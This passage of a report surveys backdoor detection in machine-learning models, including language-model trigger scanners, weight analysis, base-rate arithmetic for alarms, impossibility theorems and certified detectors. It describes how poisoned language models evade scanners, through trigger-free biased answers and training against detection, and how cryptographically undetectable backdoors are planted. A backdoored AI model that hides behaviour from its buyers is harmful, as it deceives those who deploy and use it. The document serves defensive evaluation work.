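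Microsoft presents the scanner as effective, with a low false positive rate, but lists limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and has not been tested on models that handle images. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

Later tests confirm that the scanner depends on a fixed trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports tests of a published trigger-reconstruction scanner, apparently Microsoft's, since it uses the same 510 settings. On a public model with an explicit trigger, the scanner ranked the right string first. It flagged none of 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a whole type of task, although fragments of the biased content appeared in the outputs of all 18. These models had no trigger phrase to find, and their median score was 0.14, slightly below the median of 0.17 for eight clean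 models.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests only the memorisation step, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The experiment used one generation setting rather than the full scanner's 510, so it may understate what the full scanner would find.

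A newer approach inspects a model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from the weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method failed on eight models trained to evade it, although the statistic still ranked the trigger first for some individual parts of those models. Even a clean model has a top-ranked token, so deciding whether a model has a backdoor also requires a threshold.

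Reese and colleagues, several of whom work at NIST, advise organisations to combine safeguards by checking where a model and its data came from, filtering inputs at run time and monitoring the model's behaviour in use. For critical systems, they want a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before deployment. They also consider it fairly easy to compare a purchased network's design with the published one, which would expose a backdoor built into the design rather than the weights.

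### What an alarm is worth

The same detector can look excellent in a competition and be nearly useless on a public repository, because backdoored models are much rarer there. Let π be the share of models that are backdoored. The share of flagged models that really are backdoored is then

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

MM-BD with CSO achieved a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 4% against a simple patch. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, a test with those rates would flag 92 of the 100 backdoored models among 100,000, along with 3,996 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 92 of the 4,088 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct. In a TrojAI round, where half the models were backdoored, 96% of the same test's alarms would have been correct.

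Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, and it surely differs between suppliers. A buyer who has reason to think that 5% of a supplier's models are backdoored can expect 55% of the alarms to be correct.

A second test can help a great deal, but only if its errors differ from the first test's. The table assumes the rates above for both tests.

| When the buyer rejects a model | Backdoored models rejected, of 100 | Clean models rejected, of 99,900 | Share of rejected models that are backdoored |
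|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 92 | 3,996 | 2% |
| Two independent tests both flag it | 85 | 160 | 35% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 85 | 1,998 | 4% |
| At least one of two independent tests flags it | 99 | 7,832 | 1% |

Combining trigger inversion with weight analysis is more promising than running the same detector twice, which does not give two independent tests. Two different trigger-inversion methods may not be independent either, because the same natural shortcut could make both flag a clean model. TrojAI's better results from mixing several teams' detectors also suggest that combining different detectors helps. The second test can be slow, because the buyer only needs to run it on models that the first has flagged.

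A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a detector's warning alone, because the buyer can test the trigger on the model. If a meaningless string makes a language model write the same hostile sentence whatever the question, the buyer has good reason to reject the model, even if backdoors are rare. A string that only makes the model answer harmful requests is weaker evidence, since clean models can have such strings too.

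How much a passed test lowers the risk depends on the attack. In the example, eight backdoored models remain among the 95,912 that pass, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12,000. MM-BD with CSO detected only 36% of models backdoored with Bpp, the attack that reduces the number of colours. If all the backdoors were Bpp backdoors, the risk after a pass would still be about 1 in 1,500.

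These calculations require a false positive rate, which many studies don't report. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that almost all detection strategies are tested only on backdoored models. Hasan and Hossain, for example, report that 92% of their method's alarms were correct, but this figure comes from six models that all contained backdoors.

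### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler and colleagues also asked whether any detector could work against every possible backdoor. In their model, *N* training samples come either from a clean distribution *P*₀ or from a mixture in which a share γ, the poison rate, comes from a different distribution *P*ᵦ. The detector must decide whether the samples came from the clean distribution or the mixture. Its error is the average of its false positive rate and its miss rate, so guessing gives an error of one half.

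The theorem concerns universal detectors. Such a detector must keep its error at or below some α for every pair of distributions that are far enough apart, meaning that their total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. If |*X*| is the number of different samples that could possibly occur, a universal detector can exist only if

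*N* ≥ ½ ln 2α + √( ¼(ln 2α)² + (β|*X*| − 1) ln(1/2α) ).

When infinitely many samples are possible and β is above zero, no universal detector beats guessing, because for every detector, some combination of clean data and attack reduces it to chance. This holds even for a detector with access to the training data and the exact clean distribution, so a buyer who has only the trained model and some clean samples cannot do better.

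An invented example shows why detection is difficult. Clean samples are drawn evenly from a trillion possible values, and the attacker draws from a secret set of a billion of them, so the distributions overlap by only 0.1% (β = 0.001). Every poisoned sample could also be a clean one. The only clue is that values from the smaller set repeat more often, but a training set of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no repeats. According to the formula, an error of 10% requires at least 40,000 samples, even if the whole training set is poisoned.

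With the same α and β, a universal detector would need a training set of at least 10⁹⁴² samples for the image dataset MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, also an image dataset. The lower bound is within reach only for small tables of data, such as the Iris collection of flower measurements, where it is about ten samples.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when few different samples can occur. A detector with error α exists if

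α > 2|*X*| exp( −2*N*γ²(1 − β)² / |*X*|² ).

With ten possible samples, α = 0.1, β = 0.001 and a poison rate γ of 10%, about 27,000 training samples are enough. At a poison rate of 1%, a defender needs a hundred times as many, about 2.7 million, because the formula divides by γ². This guarantee applies to a defender who has the training data and knows the clean distribution, not to a buyer who has only the weights.

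The theorem assumes that any grid of pixels can be an image and that any attack is possible, so it does not show that detectors fail in practice. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attacker, and will fail where those assumptions do not hold.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to establish a different kind of limit. They considered a malicious supplier who keeps a secret key and can use it to change the model's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. They proved two results about detecting such a backdoor.

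If the buyer can only query the model, the supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test finds even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This assumes that digital signatures are secure. The buyer's accuracy tests will therefore give the same results for both versions.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simpler kinds of model, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the buyer has the complete weights and the training data. Their proofs cover a method called random Fourier features and a type of network with a single hidden layer. The supplier uses the agreed training data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. They do not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, so a buyer with the weights of such a network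 may still be able to detect a backdoor.

### A guarantee for small, robust triggers

Detection can also come with a guarantee if it covers only some triggers. Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, describe a certified backdoor detector for image classifiers. It needs a small clean reference set and works as follows:

1. Take one clean image from each class, add random noise to it many times and record how often the model predicts each class.
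2. Average these shares over all the images. The largest average is the model's score.
3. Train a few clean models of the same design as the suspect model on the reference set, and calculate their scores.
4. Flag the suspect model if its score is higher than nearly all of theirs.

Suppose there are four classes, with one image from each. In a clean model, noise rarely changes the prediction, so each class receives about a quarter of the predictions and the score is 0.25. When a backdoored model has a small trigger that still works under noise, it assigns much of the space around every image to the target class. If noise sends each of the other three images to the target class 30% of the time, that class's average is (1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.475.

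Let σ be the strength of the noise and *s* the score that a model must exceed to be flagged. Let π be the lowest probability, among the test images, that a triggered image still goes to the target class after noise. CBD is guaranteed to detect the backdoor if

trigger size < σ( Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from RPP's theorem. With σ = 1, *s* = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the guarantee covers triggers up to a size of 1.90. If the trigger is less robust and π is 0.70, the limit falls to 0.78. A strong trigger is therefore easier to certify than a weak one.

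Xiang and colleagues tested CBD on models with random triggers of size 0.75 or less that worked more than 90% of the time. CBD detected 98% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 72% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates of 6% and 10%. Its guarantee covered 98% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. Many ordinary triggers are larger than 0.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white 3×3 square on a black part of a colour image has a size of about 5.2.

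The method also limits the false-alarm rate, provided that clean models bought from outside tend to score no higher than the models trained on the reference set. At a significance level of 5%, discarding the highest fifth of the reference scores as outliers, as Xiang and colleagues allow, raises this limit to about 24%. The guarantee does not cover attacks with several triggers or target classes.

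### How the results fit together

CBD does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because it is not a universal detector. It is guaranteed to detect only small triggers that survive noise, while the theorem places no limits on the attacker's choices. Pichler and colleagues make the same point about certified defences that smooth away very small triggers.

The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues can add to any classifier also needs only a slight change to the input, but CBD may not detect it. CBD judges a model only by its predictions for noisy images. If no efficient test can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, CBD will get the same predictions from both and give both the same verdict. The backdoor must therefore fall outside CBD's guarantee whenever the original model passes. The likely reason is that random noise breaks the trigger, which makes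 π very low.

The impossibility result of Pichler and colleagues holds even for a detector with unlimited computing time, because the data contains too little information. In the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, enough information may be available, but extracting it would take too long. The supplier in their work also does not need to poison the data, so a search for poisoned samples would find nothing.

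Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who can only poison data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy if the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of the poisoned samples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could then learn the rule by the same procedure. But a buyer has no such examples before an attack, and the proof concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

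When a supplier controls the whole training process, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest measures that do not depend on detecting a backdoor. The supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm with random numbers from the buyer. This would require considerably more computation from the supplier than the training itself, and it works only if the buyer already knows which algorithm to ask for.
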